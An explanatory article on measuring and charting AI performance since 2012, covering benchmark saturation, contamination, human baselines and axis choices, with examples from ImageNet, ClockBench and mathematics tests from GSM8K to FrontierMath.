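# How AI performance has risen since 2012, and how it is charted

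## What a chart of AI progress plots

A chart of AI progress plots some measure of AI systems' performance against time, usually the systems' release dates. Researchers, companies and governments use such charts to judge how quickly AI is improving. Since 2012 AI systems have gone from mislabeling photographs of everyday objects to reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A Google DeepMind system reached that standard in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field.

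Performance is harder to plot than dates because capability has no natural unit like the meter or the degree. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) contrasts one of the best-known AI charts with the Keeling Curve, the long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The Keeling Curve plots a physical measurement, while the AI chart plots statistical estimates, which change with the method of estimation.

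### Benchmarks, the frontier curve and human baselines

Nearly all of these charts are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, a system receives a description of each problem and the code from before the repair, then writes a change. It passes only if the changed code passes all of the hidden tests for that problem. The score is the percentage of problems solved, so a system that solves 400 of the 500 scores 80%.

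The frontier curve plots the best score any system has achieved up to each date. If four systems released in turn score 40%, 55%, 50% and 61%, the curve's values are 40%, 55%, 55% and 61%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) computes it this way, as a running maximum. The curve can never fall, even if the average system's score does.

For reference, many charts include a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, Stanford HAI reports 90.1% for people and 50.1% for the best model. The baseline depends a good deal on who took the test and how. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI system. Specialists would score much higher on questions in their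 own subject, so "above human level" means little unless the chart's makers state which people were tested.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. If the five best systems all score between 96% and 97% on a test of 200 questions, only two questions separate first place from fifth, and luck could reverse the order. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, and found saturation in nearly half. They distinguish saturation from reaching human level, since two systems can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other. They also distinguish it from stagnation, where the top systems bunch together at a low score. A stagnant benchmark can become informative again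 when a new kind of system arrives.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be below 100%. When OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not reliably solve, it found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that checked for details missing from the problem description. The faulty problems number about 82 of the benchmark's 500. A system working only from the descriptions would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, however good it was at programming.

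Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, can inflate scores past such a ceiling. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. The effect varies in size but can be large. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on the test questions averaged 53.3% across six benchmarks, against 42.5% for a version trained on clean material.

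SWE-bench Verified had both faulty questions and contamination. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and in one case the model's written reasoning contained a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. Because faulty questions lower scores at the top of a line and contamination raises them, the plotted score shows only the net effect.

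### The 2012 starting point and the vertical axes in use

Summary charts often start in 2012, the year AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a paper by the contest's organizers, describes that year as a turning point. Very few machine learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all of them did afterward, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025). A chart that starts in 2012 therefore covers the period when neural networks dominated the field.

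Starting a chart in 2012 is still a convention. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, starts one of its series in 2010 and finds that the computation used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since then. Charts of language models often begin around 2019. None of these charts shows whether progress was already under way before its starting date.

Charts differ much more in what they put on the vertical axis. Image-recognition charts traditionally plot the error rate, the percentage of answers that are wrong, so progress appears as a falling line. Most later tests use accuracy, the percentage of answers that are right, which is 100% minus the error rate. To put different tests on one chart, the AI Index expresses each year's best score as a percentage of human performance. A composite index combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. One example, Epoch AI's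 Epoch Capabilities Index, allows comparisons over longer periods than any single benchmark stays useful.

A newer kind of axis shows hours of human work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, plots the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a system completes with 50% success. Nguyen and Fithian put the time horizon of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at four minutes. Finally, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, without using questions or tasks. It is roughly the number of equally likely candidates that the model's prediction leaves open for the next word, so lower is better.

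### One series on three axes

The choice of axis can change the trend a chart appears to show, even when nobody disputes the data. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in four successive years. A chart of accuracy shows progress slowing, with yearly gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p). At 50%, a system gets one task right for every one it gets wrong, so the odds are 1. At 73%, it gets 73 right for every 27 wrong, so the odds are 2.7. Over the next two years they rise to 7.4 and then 20. The odds grow exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 each year and doubling roughly every eight months.

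The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into repeated addition, so the same four scores are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on this axis and form a straight line.

| Year | Best score | Gain in percentage points | Odds of success | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | – | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 23 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 15 | 7.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 95% | 7 | 20 | 3 |

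(The unrounded scores are 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%, which is why 88 divided by 12 does not give quite 7.4.)

The error rate falls from 50% to 27%, 12% and 5%. "Slowing", "exponential" and "steady" all describe these four numbers accurately. They can even be described as "speeding up", because the error rate shrinks by a factor of just under 2 in the first year and about 2.4 in the last. The line bends upward on an axis that counts how many times over the errors have been cut.

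Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show how general this is. Many measures with a ceiling, such as accuracy, are closely related to measures without one, such as log(1/error), and whether a gap appears to grow or shrink may depend on which is used. They compare two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be right at each check. Accuracy is the natural measure for this engineer, and there is less left to gain as it nears 100%. The other wants to hand over longer and longer jobs without checking. Suppose a job takes twenty steps in a row, each with the success rate in the table and each independent of the others. The chance of completing the job is about one in a million in year 1, 0.2% in year 2, 8% in year 3 and 36% in year 4. The last gain in accuracy, 7 points, is the smallest, but it helps this engineer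 more than all the earlier gains combined.

Statisticians often prefer the logit because it has no ceiling and treats success and failure symmetrically. But on a test of 100 questions, one more right answer moves the logit by 0.04 at a score of 50% and by 0.23 at 95%, so at high scores a single faulty question can look like a real advance. Equal steps in the logit also may not be equal steps in ability. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that the scale's spacing comes from the formula the analyst picks, and that other formulas can fit benchmark data just as well.

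Equal gains in raw score don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability either. A jump of 20 points on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, means 60 more problems solved. Vaintrob points out in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that this could reflect a broad gain in mathematical skill or one new trick that solves 60 similar problems. Changing the axis doesn't change the order of the results, so year 4 beats year 3 on every axis. Benchmark scores are therefore fairly good evidence about which system is better, but much weaker evidence about how much better it is.

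### Why single-benchmark lines tend to look S-shaped

If the logit in the example had also risen by 1 in each of the three years before the table begins, the scores would be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gains would be 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. Plotted as accuracy, the scores would form a stretched-out S that is nearly flat, then steep, then nearly flat again, even though the logit rises by 1 every year.

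Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the three parts of the curve. At the bottom, the tasks are far too hard and systems score no better than guessing, which means 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. In the middle, the difficulty roughly matches the systems' ability, and each improvement in ability visibly raises the score. At the top, the benchmark is saturated. Both flat parts are poor places to compare systems, because systems of different ability get the same score. A line that levels off near 100% is therefore no evidence that AI has stopped improving.

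The steepness of the middle part depends largely on how much the questions vary in difficulty. When they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability lets a system answer most of them, and the benchmark saturates soon afterward. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulty has a gentler slope and stays useful longer, but it has fewer questions at any one level.

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, but not always. When Krakauer fitted curves to the best scores on five benchmarks, an S-shaped curve fit best for MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A straight line fit best for MATH (competition problems) and, by a slim margin, for GSM8K (school arithmetic). These results are tentative because each benchmark had only seven to ten data points. A straight line may also fit best only because the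 data don't cover one of the flat ends of the S.

Benchmark builders aim for the bottom of the steep part of the curve, where tasks are hard for current systems but not hopeless. A test that every system fails or every system passes cannot rank them, so builders often choose questions by trying them on existing models. For MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, they ran eight models on the original questions and removed the 5,886 that most of the models got right, according to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*. The right level of difficulty rises as systems improve. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, recalls in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark on which systems started at zero, but that it now takes some cleverness to find one they have not already saturated.

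The choice of benchmarks affects any chart that collects many of them. Benchmark builders pick tasks that they expect systems to start solving soon, and when a test saturates they replace it with a harder one. The lines on such a chart are steep partly because progress has been rapid and partly because of this selection.

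## Image recognition since 2012: the ImageNet error rate

The oldest line on many summary charts comes from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a contest begun in 2010 in which programs named the objects in photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection of labeled images. The pictures fell into 1,000 categories, such as "strawberry" and "Siberian husky". The organizers scored the programs on 100,000 photographs gathered for the contest. From 2011 on, they kept the labels of those photographs secret so that entrants could not train on the answers.

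### Top-5 error

Each photograph has only one official label, even if it shows several things. If a picture labeled "strawberry" also contains an apple, nothing in the picture shows which fruit the label names. The contest therefore allowed programs five guesses per photograph. The top-5 error is the percentage of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

In symbols, let d_ij be 0 if guess j for photograph i matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. For N photographs,

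error = (1/N) Σ_i min_j d_ij

The top-5 error for an image is 0 if any of the five guesses is right. The stricter top-1 error counts only the first guess. According to the organizers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, both measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the contest used only top-5 error.

### The winners from 2010 to 2017

The organizers' paper gives the results up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives those for 2015 and 2017. The accuracy and logit columns follow from the error rates.

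| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Top-5 accuracy | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 71.8% | 0.9 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 74.2% | 1.1 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 83.6% | 1.6 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 88.3% | 2.0 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 93.3% | 2.6 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 96.43% | 3.3 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 97.75% | 3.8 |

The 15.3% error that some charts give for AlexNet comes from a second entry by the same team, which used extra training data. The runner-up in 2012, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the winning error would have been nearly flat that year. The organizers had changed some of the categories, so the two years are not perfectly comparable. As other entrants took up neural networks, the winning error kept falling, and in 2014 it almost halved.

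Between 2012 and 2017 the error rate fell by a factor of seven, while accuracy rose from 83.6% to 97.75%, a gain of 14 points, or about one sixth. From 2015 to 2017 the winners eliminated more than a third of the remaining errors, but this raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, which is barely visible on a chart of accuracy.

Whether the error rate or accuracy is more informative depends on the use. In an archive of a million photographs, the number that needed correcting by hand would have fallen from 164,000 to 22,500, which the error rate shows directly. But someone who only wanted to find most of the husky pictures was already fairly well served in 2012. The AI Index plots accuracy, scaled to human performance, so its ImageNet line is flatter than an error-rate line would be.

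The logit rose by 0.4 to 0.7 a year from 2012 to 2015 and by about 0.2 a year after that, so progress slowed even on a scale with no upper limit. Some of the remaining errors may have been faults in the labels, which better programs could not remove. The classification contest ended in 2017.

### The human figure of 5.1%

One person produced the human baseline on this chart. The organizers' paper describes two annotators. The first practiced on 500 photographs, then labeled 1,500 from the test set and got 5.1% wrong. The second practiced on 100, then labeled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Both took about a minute per photograph and could scroll or search through the 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not considering the right category.

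Reasonable choices of human baseline put the date at which AI passed "human level" between 2013 and 2017. The 2013 winner had a slightly lower error than the second annotator, and systems passed the first annotator in 2015. The organizers also computed a more generous human score from 204 photographs that both annotators had labeled, counting a photograph as correct if either of them got it right. That error was 2.4%, which no winner beat until 2017. However, it comes from only five photographs that both annotators got wrong, two of which the organizers thought were mislabeled, and a real pair of people would not always know whose answer to trust.

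In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94% from a combination of six networks, the first result below the human figure of 5.1%. The margin of 0.16 points corresponds to two or three photographs in the annotator's sample of 1,500. With a sample of that size, chance could move the human figure by about 1.1 points either way, so the result was effectively a tie. ResNet's 3.57%, later that year, was a clear win over the same annotator. This may be why *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, rather than the February paper, with being the first to beat the human figure.

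The organizers also sorted the mistakes by cause. About 37% of the first annotator's errors were confusions between similar categories, such as breeds of dog, of which the contest had more than 100. Another 24% came from overlooking the correct category. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, made few errors with breeds. Small or thin objects caused 21% of its errors and none of the annotator's, and it also had trouble with color-filtered photographs. A system could therefore beat the human score by recognizing more breeds and species while still missing things that anyone would see. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

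### Wrong labels

The organizers estimated that about 0.3% of the labels were wrong, or 5 of the 1,500 photographs. They found the five while reviewing the mistakes of the annotator and GoogLeNet, so they would have missed any wrong label that both had matched. Later checks found far more errors. These checks used top-1 accuracy, which is much harder than top-5, and the validation set, 50,000 photographs with public labels on which most researchers report their results. The best single network in He and colleagues' study had a top-5 accuracy of 94.3% but a top-1 accuracy of 78.4%.

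Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used image-recognition models to propose labels for each photograph. Where the models did not all agree with the original label, five people judged which proposals were correct. A one-point gain on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the systems tested, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

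Newer systems improved partly by getting better at guessing which of several correct labels ImageNet had used. For instance, photographs labeled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are ImageNet categories too. A program that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two of the leading systems matched it 71% of the time, evidently because they had learned patterns in how the images were labeled that have nothing to do with recognizing computers.

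In the most thorough check of the labels, trained annotators relabeled the whole validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs show objects from more than one category. One picture labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labeled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, an American snake that most people could not tell from the viper.

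Because of these label errors, a program that was always right would score at most 91.4% by the old labels, leaving aside the photographs with no valid category. EVA-02, the best classifier in the comparison, scores 91.3% by the old labels and 91.4% by the new ones. Since it is wrong on nearly 9% of the photographs by the new labels, it must have repeated some of the old labeling mistakes to score so close to that maximum. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, rises from 72.5% to 77.6% with the new labels. Across the models compared, Volkov and colleagues found that relabeling helped general-purpose models most and specialized ImageNet classifiers least.

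These faults matter less for the contest's own error rate, because five guesses often include both the right name and the wrong one. If roughly 12% of the labels in the hidden test set are wrong, SENet's guesses must often have included the wrong label for it to reach an error of 2.25%. The drop from 28% to a few percent is far too large and steady for bad labels to explain, but differences of about a percentage point near the bottom, including the one between the human and the machine in early 2015, are hard to interpret.

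### A new set of photographs

Even with correct labels, systems might do worse on photographs that researchers haven't been using for years. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr that users had uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Online workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given category. The researchers then chose images that workers had selected about as often as they selected the original ones, and removed any wrong labels by hand.

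Every system did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy. The best one fell from 83% to 72%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The ranking hardly changed, and a gain of one point on the old images corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones. Later systems lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had merely been tuning their systems to the old test.

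Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the images that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step. Ten or so workers give only a rough estimate of how recognizable an image is, so some of the new images had passed partly by luck. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

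The improvement since 2012 therefore also appears on new photographs, but the scores are lower, which complicates the comparison with humans. A top-5 accuracy of 90% would be well below the first annotator's 94.9%, but a fair comparison isn't possible because Recht and colleagues did not test people on the new ImageNet photographs. They did test people on a similar remake of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and found that the change of images made no significant difference to people's accuracy.

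Researchers have also made harder versions of ImageNet, often by collecting photographs that existing systems get wrong. This method also collects mislabeled photographs, because a system that names one correctly is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label, so a low score on it can understate how well AI recognizes images.

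### Recognizing a clock and reading it

One of ImageNet's 1,000 categories is "analog clock", and a system gets full credit for naming the object even if it can't tell the time. ClockBench, which the designer Alek Safar launched in 2025, tests the ability to read the time with 720 questions about 180 specially drawn clocks. At launch, five people scored 89.1% and the best of 11 models scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

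By March 2026 the best model, a version of GPT-5.4, had reached 50.6%, still about 40 points behind people. (Stanford HAI gives 50.6% in the body of the 2026 AI Index and 50.1% in the summary.) Accuracy had risen 37 points in a short time, and the gap may soon close. The models also made larger mistakes than people did. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' was between one and three hours. Errors that large suggest that a model has misunderstood the clock, for instance by confusing the hour hand with the minute hand.

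Strong results on other measures were a poor predictor of performance on clocks. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, but it read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly. Longer reasoning did not necessarily help either. On ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the test's own leaderboard, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons first scored 14.4%.

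Training models on images of clocks has only partly helped them tell the time. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues, who trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar clock styles but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. The ImageNet line passed its human baseline in 2015 because systems had become better than one practiced person at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Reading a clock also requires working out how the parts of a picture relate, which the contest did not measure.

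## Competition mathematics: from the MATH test to open problems

Since 2021, five tests have served in turn as the main measure of AI's mathematical ability, with harder tests replacing easier ones as AI scores neared the maximum. Charts usually show the results as several steep lines, one starting near the bottom as another reaches the top.

| Test | Contents | Early score | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
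| GSM8K | School arithmetic, about 1,000 test questions | about 55% (October 2021) | 96.4% (June 2024) |
| MATH | High-school contest problems, 5,000 test questions | 6.9% (March 2021) | 94.8% (end of 2024) |
| AIME | Two 15-question exams a year | 12% (2024) | 100% (December 2025) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Six problems a year, 42 points | 28 points (2024) | 42 points (July 2026) |
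| FrontierMath | 338 problems written by experts | under 2% (November 2024) | 94% (September 2026) |

### GSM8K and MATH

Hired writers composed the 8,500 word problems in GSM8K, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. One problem is to work out how many sodas are left from three 12-packs after six people have drunk various numbers of them. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues expected a bright middle school student to be able to solve every problem (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). A language model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) solved 20.6%. Their best system scored about 55%. It used GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to write 100 solutions to each problem and a second network, called a verifier, to choose among them.

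In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model answering once would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which was trained on practice problems written by a larger model and also used a verifier. By then GSM8K was close to saturation. OpenAI had reported 92% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic reported 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A few of the questions are faulty, so scores had little room left to rise.

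*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder test with 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One of the easier problems is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (the answer is seven). A program checks only the final answer. The models tested at launch scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

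Hendrycks and colleagues also extrapolated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. In their tests, the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 15 times as many parameters, scored 6.9%. The score therefore rose about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining another 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases, from 1.5 billion parameters to roughly 10^35.

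In June 2022 Google's Minerva, a 540-billion-parameter language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3% on MATH. It was about 10^23 times smaller than the extrapolation required. Hendrycks and colleagues had correctly predicted that large gains would take new methods rather than bigger models. One new method was to have models write out their reasoning before answering. This had lowered accuracy in the MATH experiments of early 2021. Seven months later Cobbe and colleagues found the opposite on GSM8K, where their 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it had to answer immediately. Both extrapolations had varied the size of the model while holding the method fixed.

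### The 2021 forecasts

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of MATH, commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best score on the test. The forecasters expected about 13% by the end of June 2022, 21% a year later, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Even these forecasts surprised Steinhardt, who had thought the test would stay hard for longer.

Minerva's result came out just before the first deadline and nearly matched the forecast for 2025. Steinhardt reviewed the contest in *AI forecasting one year in* and later wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the true score fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. The experts Steinhardt talked to had also underestimated progress.

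The timing makes the forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. Google's paper on Minerva gave 6.9% as the best previously published score, so the record had not risen for more than a year before it jumped 43 points. If the first deadline had fallen a week earlier, the forecast of 13% would have been too optimistic. The longer forecasts are harder to excuse. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, to predict the best score as of the start of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%.

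### Human level on MATH

The human figures for MATH come from six university students. Hendrycks and colleagues gave them one hour to solve 20 randomly chosen problems without a calculator. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. A three-time Olympiad gold medalist got 18, or 90%, and so did another experienced competitor. The remaining three got 13, 14 and 15.

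AI reached human level on the MATH test in June 2022 if the baseline is the doctoral student, and in 2024 if it is the gold medalist. The average score of the six, 72%, would give a date in between. A chart that divides AI scores by a human score, as the AI Index does, would put Minerva at 126% of human performance using the doctoral student's score and 56% using the gold medalist's.

Even the earlier date depends on how Minerva took the test. It generated many solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer. With only one solution per problem, it scored 33.6%, below the doctoral student, who also had only one try.

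Twenty problems are too few to measure a person's ability precisely. A score of 40% has a standard error of 11 points, so the doctoral student could plausibly have scored anywhere from 20% to 60% on the full test. None of the six scores is the highest people could reach, because the gold medalist's two mistakes were arithmetic slips, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought an expert with enough time could in theory get everything right.

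### AIME and the Olympiad

As scores on MATH approached the maximum, companies began reporting results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour exam for strong high-school students. Its 15 answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o averaged 12% on the 2024 exams and that o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, averaged 74%. Fifteen months later, in December 2025, the company reported 100% for GPT-5.2 on the 2025 exams.

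Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have nine hours over two days to write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems for 28 points, one short of a gold medal. However, people first translated the problems into a formal language, and AlphaProof took three days to solve three of them, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*.

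In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems for 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff. This time they read the problems in ordinary language and kept to the time limit, which is arguably a bigger advance than the seven extra points.

Scores also depend on the choice of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five solved problems ranked between 5 and 25 on a difficulty scale used by olympiad coaches. Two months earlier, Google's model had solved a problem ranked 30 from the American national olympiad. The sixth Olympiad problem was much harder, and both systems failed it. If the exam had included two problems that hard, the same systems might have scored 28 again.

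In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had earned perfect scores of 42 on the Olympiad, the news agency AFP reported. According to the broadcaster NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The Olympiad provides an unusually good human baseline because hundreds of people take the same paper each year, but it can't measure improvement beyond 42 points.

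### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 to test AI on mathematics well beyond school contests. Professional mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems for it, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, added later, consists of research-level mathematics. Epoch AI said that some Tier 4 problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades".

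The best early model solved less than 2% of the problems, Scientific American reported. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model. In Epoch AI's own results, GPT-5 led in September 2025 with 24.8%, as quoted in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, almost exactly the 40% that survey participants had predicted, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Benjamin Todd, a writer who reviewed a year and a half of AI forecasts in October 2026, gives 94% for September 2026.

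Part of the last jump came from repairs to the test. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If the flags were right, a flawless mathematician would have scored only about 67%. The next month Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The repaired benchmark has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. The scores of 40.7% and 94% are from different versions of the benchmark.

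OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems. This arrangement became controversial after the o3 announcement. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), OpenAI could see nearly all of the problems and solutions apart from 50 that Epoch AI held back, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. For Tier 4, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in private use. Outsiders cannot verify that a company kept such a promise, but they can compare scores on the held-back problems with scores on the rest.

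About forty strong students and specialists at MIT also attempted 23 FrontierMath problems, working in eight teams with 4.5 hours and internet access. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but not the combined results of all eight.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

With only 30 AIME questions a year, luck plays a large part. If a system has probability p of solving a question of the usual difficulty, its score on n questions has a standard error of

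√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.9 and n = 30, the standard error is √(0.09/30) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. A system whose true level is 90% could score 80% one year and 100% the next. At a true level of 50%, the standard error is 9.1 points. On MATH's 5,000 test questions, a system at 90% has a standard error of 0.4 points. Companies often run a system on the same AIME papers many times and report the average. This reduces the random variation between runs, but not the variation due to which 30 questions the examiners set.

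Scores also depend on how many attempts a system gets. OpenAI's o1 averaged 74% on AIME with one answer per question, 83% when it took a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose from 1,000. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six, so the two runs together scored 17%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025 models had between them solved 57% of FrontierMath problems, more than twice GPT-5's score the month before.

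Scores also depend on how much computation a model is allowed. Epoch AI normally stops a model after a million tokens (pieces of words) per problem. Google's system in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48%, with no limit on tokens or on calls to the underlying model. The version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released scored about 10% in Epoch AI's test, far below the figure OpenAI had announced for a different version with more computation. A frontier curve that takes the highest score from any source combines results obtained under all these different conditions.

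Contamination affects the older tests most. The contests behind MATH go back decades, and many of the problems were on public websites before the benchmark existed. AIME questions are new each year, but solutions appear online soon after the exam. A score on the 2025 AIME is therefore more convincing if the model was trained before the exam.

Every test in the table except the Olympiad grades only the final answer. A model can reach the right number through a bad argument, as Cobbe and colleagues noted about GSM8K. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that contests with whole-number answers require rather different skills than proof-based contests or mathematicians' work do. Results from early 2025 gave some evidence for this: models that did very well on AIME initially did badly on the American national olympiad, which requires proofs.

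The gap has since narrowed. In the First Proof challenge in February 2026, mathematicians set ten research-level questions that models were unlikely to have seen, and AI systems solved more than half with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In a second batch in June, the best model got "six or seven" of the ten right, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Grading by final answer avoids this uncertainty about the count, as does writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

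### After the top of the scale

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

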